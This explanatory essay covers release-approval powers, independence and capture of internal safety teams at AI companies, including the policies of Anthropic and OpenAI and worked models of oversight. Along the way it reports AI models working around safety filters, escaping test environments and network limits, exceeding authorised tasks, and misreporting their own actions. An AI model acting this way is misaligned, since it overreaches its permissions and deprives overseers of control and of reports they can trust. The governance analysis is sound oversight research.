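# Internal safety teams with their own release-approval power: independence, capture and mission drift

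## Release approval, exemptions and independence: the basic terms

An internal safety team is a group of specialists inside an organisation who examine whether its products could cause serious harm. In many organisations the team gives its opinion and others decide. Some organisations give the team the power to approve or stop a release, and sometimes they also exempt it from reviews that everyone else must pass. A release here means any step that makes a system available for use, whether to the public, selected customers or the organisation's own staff. AI companies have set up such arrangements for their most capable models over the past few years. Banks, aircraft makers, medicine manufacturers and armed forces have had them for much longer.

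### One release, from training to launch

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model in two versions: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes much of the process that led to the release.

Before training ended, staff and outside experts began testing several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different stages, for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Some tests used an earlier copy without the usual trained-in refusals, because refusals lower a model's score even when it has the capability being tested. Anthropic's staff were also using the model by then, and monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs it worked around safety filters or started helper programs with permission checks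 switched off. Use by staff is a release under the definition above, and it has its own release gate, a point at which somebody must approve the release before it can go ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on this review before internal deployment.

Outside testers' findings also fed into both the risk assessment and the launch decision, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The company then set the model's risk level based on the version it planned to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", but still launched the model, with filters on the public version that block certain biology and cybersecurity requests. Release approval can therefore be conditional, and much of what a safety team achieves may come from the conditions it attaches.

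The central figure in release approval at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This policy is Anthropic's published frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For the previous model, in June 2026, specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the officer then made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination" of how the model changed the company's latest risk analysis. That determination is a judgement about risk rather than an order to launch, but the officer's duties under the current policy also include approving deployment decisions on the basis of such judgements.

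Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which cover its models together, go through a longer approval chain. In the August report, Anthropic supports its case on misalignment with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This makes the report much like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints part of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already pose.

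Several people can therefore stop a release, at least one that depends on a new Risk Report. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the outside critic thezvi, read an earlier version of the policy as setting up "veto points" for executives, board and Trust, but objected that the company can change the text at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. Changes now need the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. A government can also stop a release from outside. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to its June models after a US export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* recorded.

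### Four powers

The people discussed here hold quite different powers that tend to be lumped together as "approval." A safety team may hold any of four such powers.

- The power to advise: the team gives its view, and somebody else may ignore it. Anthropic's outside testers are in this position.
- The power to delay: the team can hold a release back for a fixed time or until a test is finished, after which the release goes ahead unless someone with more authority objects.
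- The power to veto: the team can stop a release that others want, but it cannot make a release happen.
- The power to approve alone: the team can release on its own signature, with no second reviewer.

The distinctions between these powers are not perfectly sharp. A team that can renew a delay without limit effectively has a veto, and advice that the adviser may publish can have more influence than a veto that nobody dares to use. The important distinction is between a veto and sole approval. Giving a team a veto adds a reviewer and keeps the existing ones, but giving it sole approval may lead the others to drop out.

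Suppose, for illustration, that management would release 30 of every 100 dangerous models, that the safety team would release 10, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both must approve a release, only 3 get through (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). If the safety team decides alone, 10 do. If either can approve a release without the other, 37 do, because a dangerous model needs to get past only one of them. Giving a careful safety team sole approval is therefore a clear improvement on letting management decide alone, but worse than requiring both to approve.

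The figure of 3 is probably too hopeful, because reviewers' mistakes are usually related. Both reviewers may rely on the same test results, and a flawed test will mislead both. In the worst case, the safety team has come to think like management and lets through the same 30 models, so its veto adds nothing. Two reviewers will also hold up more harmless releases than either would alone, including releases that fix a safety problem.

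### Three kinds of exemption

An exemption is a standing permission for a unit, or for a kind of work, to skip part of ordinary release governance, meaning the reviews, waiting periods and sign-offs that an organisation's releases normally have to pass. Exemptions are common and often sensible. For example, Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests for models that do not advance on what it already has, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. The exemptions that matter most for a safety team affect whether other people can check its work, and they come in three kinds.

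An exemption from second review lets a team release without the judgement of another person. The usual argument for it is that a second signature may be a formality if nobody outside the team understands the tests. An exemption from a waiting period reduces the time available for review. The argument for this one is urgency, as when a team must replace a faulty filter while attackers are exploiting it. The rules may still require a second reviewer, but a reviewer who receives the file an hour before launch cannot do much with it.

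An exemption from reporting keeps others from learning about a mistake, so they can't correct it afterwards. The argument for such an exemption is that some information should stay secret. Test results on biological weapons, for example, could help someone build one. But information can be kept from the public and still be shared with a smaller group. Anthropic commits to showing the full text of its Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, though it cuts sensitive material from the public versions. It also commits to showing the full text to an outside reviewer when the model is highly capable and the cuts are large. That reviewer has 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not yet require the comments to arrive before the board and the Trust have finished their own review.

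Each kind of exemption does limited damage while the other checks remain in place. A team that skips the waiting period but must report the next morning still has to explain itself. A team that holds all three exemptions and can also approve alone could release a dangerous system without anyone outside the team knowing until it caused harm.

### Independence, capture and mission drift

Whether a safety team uses its powers well depends in part on its independence, meaning how far it can judge without pressure from people who gain or lose by its judgement. Independence has several parts, and an organisation can grant one and withhold the others. Internal auditors, who check on the board's behalf whether a company manages its risks properly, have worked out these parts in some detail. *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a 2020 paper from their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors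 (IIA), sets out most of them.

The IIA wants the board, not management, to hire and fire the head of audit, because someone the head of products can fire will find it hard to hold up a product. The board should also approve the audit plan and the resources for it. A safety team that has to ask the model's builders for computing time can test only as much as they allow. The reporting line determines who hears bad news first. The IIA has the head of audit report primarily to the board and meet it without managers present. Access to information means being able to reach the people and data the work requires without permission from those under review.

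Pay is not on the IIA's list, but it should be. A reviewer with a bonus tied to the launch date, or with shares that will rise if the launch succeeds, has a reason to approve the release that is unrelated to safety. Anthropic bars outside organisations that review its Risk Reports from holding any financial interest in the company, and the same rule covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation's chain of command. Such a rule is much harder to apply to a company's own employees, because the company pays their salaries.

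Capture happens when a unit comes to serve the interests of the people it is supposed to check. For example, a safety team that relies on the product division for computing time and promotions might begin to settle its objections in private and approve launches it would once have held back. Formal independence makes capture harder but doesn't rule it out. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists capture by senior management among the main limitations of internal audit, even though internal audit reports to the board and has more formal protection than almost any other department.

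Mission drift is a gradual change in what a unit does, away from the purpose for which it was given its powers. For instance, a team allowed to skip review for urgent security fixes might start shipping small improvements under the same permission, and two years later be shipping whole products. Drift differs from capture, which concerns whose interests the team serves, though each can contribute to the other. Drift can happen even when nobody has pressured the team and all its members mean well.

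### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model, a standard scheme among auditors, divides the work of managing risk among three roles, called lines. According to Schuett, most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular in finance. People in the first line build and run things. At an AI company, they include the engineers who train a model and the managers who sell it. They remain responsible for the risks they create, however many specialists support them. People in the second line support and challenge the first with expertise, testing and monitoring, and most safety teams belong here. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their work and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators may add a further layer. The lines need not match the organisation chart, so one team can easily have duties from more than one line.

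Combining decision-making with auditing threatens a team's independence. According to the IIA, internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions, including decisions about risk, and by not giving assurance on anything for which they are or recently were responsible. If a board does give its head of audit such responsibilities, it needs a qualified third party to check that area. By contrast, the IIA regards the specialists who support and challenge the builders as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their work forms part of management's decisions.

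A safety team that approves releases takes part in the decision. If the board later asks whether a launch was sound, the team would have to assess its own approval, and it would have a strong incentive to find that the evidence was good enough. A team with a veto has the same problem, since choosing not to use it is also a decision. Safety teams can still have power over releases, but someone else has to audit how they use it.

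Anthropic's policy shows how easily one office can accumulate several roles. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy in unclear cases and receives reports of violations. As a partial safeguard, staff may report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct must also reach a board member. An outside firm reviews compliance roughly once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were right.

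The same issue arises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six large AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. This structure is close to the Three Lines Model. But if the internal team also approves releases, it will be checking controls that its own approvals relied on.

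Auditors disagree about how strictly to keep the roles apart. The IIA replaced its 2020 paper in July 2026. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the new text still keeps internal audit away from decision-making authority. Yet the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) also allow a head of audit to take on work from the support-and-challenge role if safeguards are in place. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, asks whether the revised model still separates those who give assurance from those who help to make decisions. A team with its own release signature seems to belong with the decision-makers, since signing off a release is a decision.

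The model leaves open whether such a team should exist. A specialist team may see dangers that ordinary reviewers miss, and a hurried company may listen only if the team has power over releases. But once the other reviewers have stepped aside, that power may leave nobody in a position to notice when the team is wrong. The question is whether giving a safety team special powers and exemptions makes dangerous releases less likely than ordinary release governance would.

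## Who can approve or stop a model release at AI companies

At most AI companies, safety specialists assess the risk of a release and executives decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic comes closest to giving someone in a safety role a veto. OpenAI says its safety advisers cannot block a launch, although a committee of its board can.

### Anthropic

The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive each draft Risk Report together with colleagues' criticism of it, and both must approve it. The policy has no rule for breaking a tie, so, read literally, it appears to let either of them block the report. It describes the officer as a "designated member of staff" and specifies no reporting line or protection against dismissal, so it is unclear how long an officer could hold out against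 the chief executive. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His status as a co-founder makes him hard to push aside, but his role as chief science officer also gives him a stake in the research under review.

The officer's duties beyond launches include approving decisions about developing models, checking major contracts against the policy, and making sure that enough resources go into carrying it out.

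The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a narrower role. They need to approve a decision only if marginal risk, Anthropic's argument about the dangers that other developers already pose, plays "a major role" in it. If Anthropic relies on this argument at all and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and its own efforts to warn the public. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument's role is major. It will probably be the chief executive and the officer, who could then influence whether their own decision needs further approval.

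Since April this year, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. It also approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. This gives it some added influence and better access to information, but it still has no general power to stop a release.

When Anthropic launches a model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If the model is only for internal use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by a misaligned system. In its next Risk Report, the company must also review how it decided to deploy the model internally. Staff may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders can read about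 its risks.

An earlier change to the policy may matter more for the officer's position than any of these details. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It also stopped listing in advance the controls that future models would need, which it had found too rigid, and now assesses how strong the argument for safety is. The company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. However, an officer who wants to stop a launch can no longer point to a missing control from the list, and has to persuade the chief executive that the argument for safety is too weak.

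### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The central body at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes as having members from different parts of the company. Staff first run automated tests on a new model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group then judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, and it can ask for deeper testing if there isn't enough evidence. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase existing dangers, while one at "Critical" could create a new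 kind of threat.

The second stage concerns safeguards. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. Staff write a second report describing the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

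After that, the matter goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation because, in OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, which it may renew, and provides the resources for the whole framework. The group has very little independence by the measures internal auditors care about, such as appointments, budget and reporting line. It does have the power to make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, but that decision only starts a review.

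OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* appears to set a firmer rule. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds enough safeguards. But for details of who decides on deployment, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which leadership makes the final decision.

### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above the chief executive. When the board formed the committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions for which he was responsible.

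That September the committee became independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until they were satisfied about safety. They also reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released that month. The Preparedness Framework later confirmed that the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

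The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not oppose the change. Under the Delaware terms, the committee belongs to the foundation, and Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the corporation's. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the launch. On safety matters, the corporation's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

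On paper, the committee can veto a release, and it sits outside management. It is unknown whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Like most boards, the committee relies on others for information. OpenAI promised it regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, so it matters who those teams work for.

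### The 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the company in July 2026. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations at the same time, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head of safety. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, presented the change as giving safety a more direct role in launch decisions (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

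This argument has some merit, because safety staff who work alongside researchers are likely to hear about a problem months before a launch, when it is easier to fix. But their objections now go through an executive who is also responsible for research progress and who may lose time or prestige if a model is late. The formal approval process has not changed, and the advisory group still makes recommendations to leadership, which makes the final decision.

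In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. It also reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described the move as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

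An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

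Both accounts describe separate leaders handling separate dangers, an arrangement The Next Web noted was not in dispute. They disagree largely about whether several leaders with a common boss still amount to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Under OpenAI's own rules, an advisory group assesses a model's danger level and leadership decides what to do about it. The Preparedness team therefore never owned the judgement that a model had become critically dangerous, although The Next Web argued that a named team used to own it and no longer does. Separating experts on biology and cybersecurity could still weaken the evidence that the advisory group and leadership receive, because somebody else would have to notice a danger that involves both fields. The same article also gives a reason for separating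 them, which is that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten.

### The August slowdown and GPT-6 Astra

The new arrangement soon faced a hard case when OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI gave this as one reason for slowing down. The other was an incident in which different OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

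OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI did not say who had made the decision. In 2025 the company had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework after Astra had possibly reached that threshold. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if there were no pause. If he is right, safety staff have some influence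 that isn't written into any framework, but they can use it only by threatening to resign.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the initial finding. By then the company had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The Critical finding led to more conditions on the release, as the framework calls for, but did not prevent it.

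The August measures gave safety staff a shared power to directly stop training and testing, but not releases. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An incident on 20 September suggests this rule is hard to follow. A research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

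### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The company had intended to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

Jain gave the reasons. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, or went beyond the task it was authorised to do. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, including by failing to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. Mint also reports that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe. The model had improved in other ways, and was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits,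 and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Neither Rai nor Mint names the person who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated would have made it, possibly on the advisory group's recommendation. The board's committee could also have ordered a halt. Companies often have a specialist explain a decision that somebody else made, so Jain's explanation doesn't show that Jain's team stopped the launch.

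It is also unclear which rule the model failed. Exceeding authority and misreporting actions are not among the three dangers the framework tracks. They would matter under the framework if the model had also reached a threshold in, say, cybersecurity, because OpenAI would then need to show that its safeguards could handle a misaligned model. Jain's "bar" may have come from that requirement or from a separate standard for products.

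Press reports differ on how final the decision was. Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release, Mint reported that it had scrapped its October plans, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model at some commercial cost, but it is weaker evidence about the safety team's power. A veto matters when somebody with authority wants to go ahead, and none of these reports describes anyone at OpenAI arguing for the launch.

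### The Deployment Safety Board

Approval rules work only if people submit their releases for review. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them. In at least one confirmed case, a release bypassed the board.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later acknowledged that small tests had used it and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

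*The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes two further episodes. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. The following year, according to Hagey, Altman told a senior colleague that OpenAI's legal department thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review. When the colleague checked, the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that impression.

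The Indian case is the best established because Microsoft confirmed it. The other two deserve more caution because they come largely from people involved in the conflict that led to Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Still, all three point to the same weakness, which is that the joint board depended on the people who wanted a release to tell it that one was coming, and OpenAI's directors depended on Altman to tell them what the joint board had approved. Toner found the discrepancy only by asking for documents.

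### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides, and the documents described here date from 2025.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 comes closest to collective approval. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability, staff draw up a response plan, and one or more corporate councils review and approve it. Two of these councils belong to Google DeepMind, one for responsibility and safety and the other for the safety of highly general AI. A third covers trust and compliance across Google. Senior people with safety responsibilities sit on the DeepMind councils alongside other executives, but the framework doesn't give safety staff a separate veto.

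Microsoft and Meta leave the decision to executives. Under the framework Microsoft published in February 2025, staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards and send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Under Meta's framework from the same month, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields where necessary. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards.

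xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different approach in its framework of August 2025. It planned to make particular employees "risk owners", each responsible for reducing certain risks, and it set some numerical limits for deployment. One of these required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A fixed limit has the advantage that an executive cannot easily argue with it. But it is only as good as the number, and a model that lies in 49% of such cases would pass.

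### Which powers safety teams have

The table compares the written rules. Its last column shows the strongest power the rules give safety staff over a release, not counting board committees.

| Company and date of rules | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule | Power of safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Veto, through the officer |
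| OpenAI, April and October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board; its safety committee can halt a release | Advice |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safety and research staff | Corporate councils | Not specified | Part in a joint decision |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who evaluate the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | Advice |
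| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Leadership team | Not specified | Advice |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear |

Most safety teams can only advise. The power to delay a release exists mainly at board level. OpenAI gave its board committee this power in 2024, and since the Delaware undertakings the committee can also stop a release altogether. Anthropic's officer is the only safety official in the table with an individual veto, but the officer is part of the company's management, and the specialists who do the testing can only advise.

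None of these companies has published a rule that lets a safety team release a model alone, but OpenAI's rules don't exclude it. They allow the chief executive, Sam Altman, to designate another person to make the final decision, and don't say who may be chosen. If Altman designated the executive who runs both research and safety, one person would be responsible for building the model, checking it and approving its release, and only the board could overrule that person's decision.

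## When a safety team's approval power improves oversight and when it weakens it

People who want a safety team to have the final say on releases usually argue from expertise. Judging whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus takes knowledge of laboratory work, test design, and how much a model's written advice would help in the lab. A director or product manager voting on the question will mostly ask the safety team what to think. Requiring their approval too may even do harm, because everyone else believes that a second person has checked.

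Urgency and secrecy, the usual grounds for exemptions, do less to support sole approval. Urgency is a good reason to let a team tighten safeguards on its own authority, but a much weaker reason to let it launch new models, since the main cost of launching a week later is usually commercial. Secrecy does less to support sole approval because adding a second vetted reviewer raises the risk of a leak only slightly.

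The most serious argument for giving a safety team sole approval over releases is commercial pressure. An executive whose competitor has just launched a better model may accept a risk that the safety specialists would not, and OpenAI's framework allows its chief executive to do so. Sole approval would remove this danger, but so would a veto, which lets the team block any release it considers too risky. Sole approval adds only the power to release a model that other people want to hold back, and it is hard to see why a safety team would need that power except for urgent fixes.

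### What a company loses when nobody else reviews

If only one team approves releases, that team is a single point of failure. People who want a doubtful release approved know they only have to win over, mislead or wear down that team. Oversight can also fail by accident. If a bug in the team's test for sabotage lets every model pass, nobody else is responsible for questioning the results.

People are also bad at finding faults in tests they designed themselves. A second reviewer can help without having the same expertise, because many useful questions are simple, such as whether the team tested the version being released and whether anyone on the team disagreed. For example, according to Keach Hagey, Helen Toner asked for the paperwork on three additions to GPT-4 and discovered that two lacked the joint board's approval.

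Giving a safety team sole approval power also changes how everyone else behaves. Product managers can start to treat safety as another department's job, and an engineer who notices something odd may assume that the safety team already knows. This is a weaker objection to sole approval than it seems, because adding reviewers can dilute responsibility too. If two people must both sign, each may rely on the other to have read the file.

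### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how much depends on the chance of capture. Suppose a safety team catches 90% of dangerous models, an ordinary release board of senior managers catches 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If the team decides alone, 10% of dangerous models get through. If the team and the board must both approve, 4% get through (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). If the board decides alone, 40% get through.

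Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the product side has captured the team, and that a captured team approves every model. The team alone then lets through 37% of dangerous models, because it misses all of them if captured and a tenth of them otherwise (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37). If the board must also approve, 14.8% get through (0.37 × 0.4 = 0.148). If c is the chance of capture, the team alone misses a share of 0.1 + 0.9c, which reaches the board's 40% when c is one third. If c is higher than that, the company would be safer leaving the decision to the board than to the team alone.

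The board is therefore more useful when the team is less trustworthy. It stops an additional 6 dangerous models in every 100 if the team is honest, and about 22 if there is a 30% chance that the team has been captured.

Joint approval also blocks more safe models than a single reviewer would. If two reviewers each independently block 10% of safe models, together they block 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19).

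| Who must approve | Dangerous models released, honest team | Dangerous models released, 30% chance of capture | Safe models blocked, honest team | Safe models blocked, 30% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Team alone | 10% | 37% | 10% | 7% |
| Team and board | 4% | 14.8% | 19% | 16.3% |

Whether adding the board is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they would do. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. With an honest team, adding the board stops 3 more dangerous models and blocks about 86 more safe ones. If the team has a 30% chance of being captured, the board stops about 11 more dangerous models and blocks about 88 more safe ones. Blocking that many safe models would be absurd if the danger were rude emails, but it seems worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, particularly since developers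 can usually improve a blocked model and submit it again.

The last column implies that a captured team would look more efficient to managers who judge it by its false alarms, because a team that approves everything never delays a harmless product.

All of this assumes that the board reviews each model independently. If the board always follows the team, the share of dangerous models released goes back up from 14.8% to 37%, even though both still sign every release. If the board follows the team half the time, the share is 25.9%. The share also rises if whatever captured the team also captures the board, reaching about 33% when the two are always captured together.

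The example also treats the 90% and the 60% as fixed, but they probably aren't. How hard people look for problems depends on whether their findings will affect the decision, and what they report depends on who gains from the report. Economists have studied both effects in general models of organisations.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a principal, who could be a company's board, and an agent, who could be its safety team. The two can carry out one of several projects or none, and all the projects look alike at the start. Some are bad enough that neither party would pick a project at random.

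The principal has probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. Each chooses how hard to look, and a higher probability requires more effort. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth b to the agent. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's choice suits the principal. Likewise, the agent gets βb on average from the principal's favourite.

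When the principal has formal authority, an informed principal picks the project it likes best, and an uninformed one accepts whatever an informed agent proposes. When the agent has formal authority, an informed agent chooses, and an uninformed one accepts the principal's suggestion. Before the cost of looking, the principal can expect:

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the principal decides
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the agent decides

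When the principal decides, the agent's gain from investigating more is proportional to (1 − E)b, because the agent's findings make no difference whenever the principal is also informed. When the agent decides, that gain is proportional to (1 − βE)b, which is larger if β is below 1. The principal's incentive to investigate falls from (1 − αe)B to (1 − e)B. Delegating the decision therefore makes the agent investigate more and the principal less.

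Suppose, for illustration, that B and b both equal 1, the cost of looking is the square of the effort, and the two parties prefer the same project half the time (α = β = 0.5). If the principal decides, the agent learns the facts 29% of the time and the principal 43% of the time. If the agent decides, these figures swap. The principal does slightly better by keeping authority, with a payoff of 0.33 against 0.30. Delegating is better for the principal when the two agree more than about 70% of the time, though with perfect agreement it makes no difference who decides.

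This supports giving a safety team approval power. Testers who expect executives to overrule them have less reason to spend months on a difficult test, so giving the team the final decision might raise its 90% in the worked example to, say, 95%. But the board's 60% would fall, since its members would have less reason to study a decision they no longer make. Aghion and Tirole also note that delegation can make the agent investigate less if it has an easy option that suits it and hurts the principal. For example, a safety team with the final decision might protect its reputation by rejecting difficult releases without testing them properly.

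Under this model, a board can also lose control while keeping its formal authority. A poorly informed principal accepts the agent's proposal for fear of picking something worse, and this happens more often when the principal oversees many agents or must decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working out the details, that an agent may submit a proposal late if the principal would dislike it, to avoid being overruled. If so, a safety file that arrives the night before a launch deserves closer review than usual, even though the board has little time for it.

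Adding reviewers may not help if they all want the same thing. When several reviewers share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and under some common assumptions about costs, together they discover less than one would alone. Reviewers with conflicting interests have more reason to inform themselves, and one of them is more likely to use a veto. A safety team's second reviewer should therefore probably come from a group with a different outlook, such as the security department or a board committee.

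Aghion and Tirole's model fits some of a safety team's work better than the rest. It concerns initiative, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, which they contrast with monitoring, where everyone knows what misconduct looks like and closer checking always improves behaviour. Inventing a test for a new danger takes initiative, and too much interference could discourage it. Approving an AI model that failed its tests is misconduct, so the board should check for that as closely as it can.

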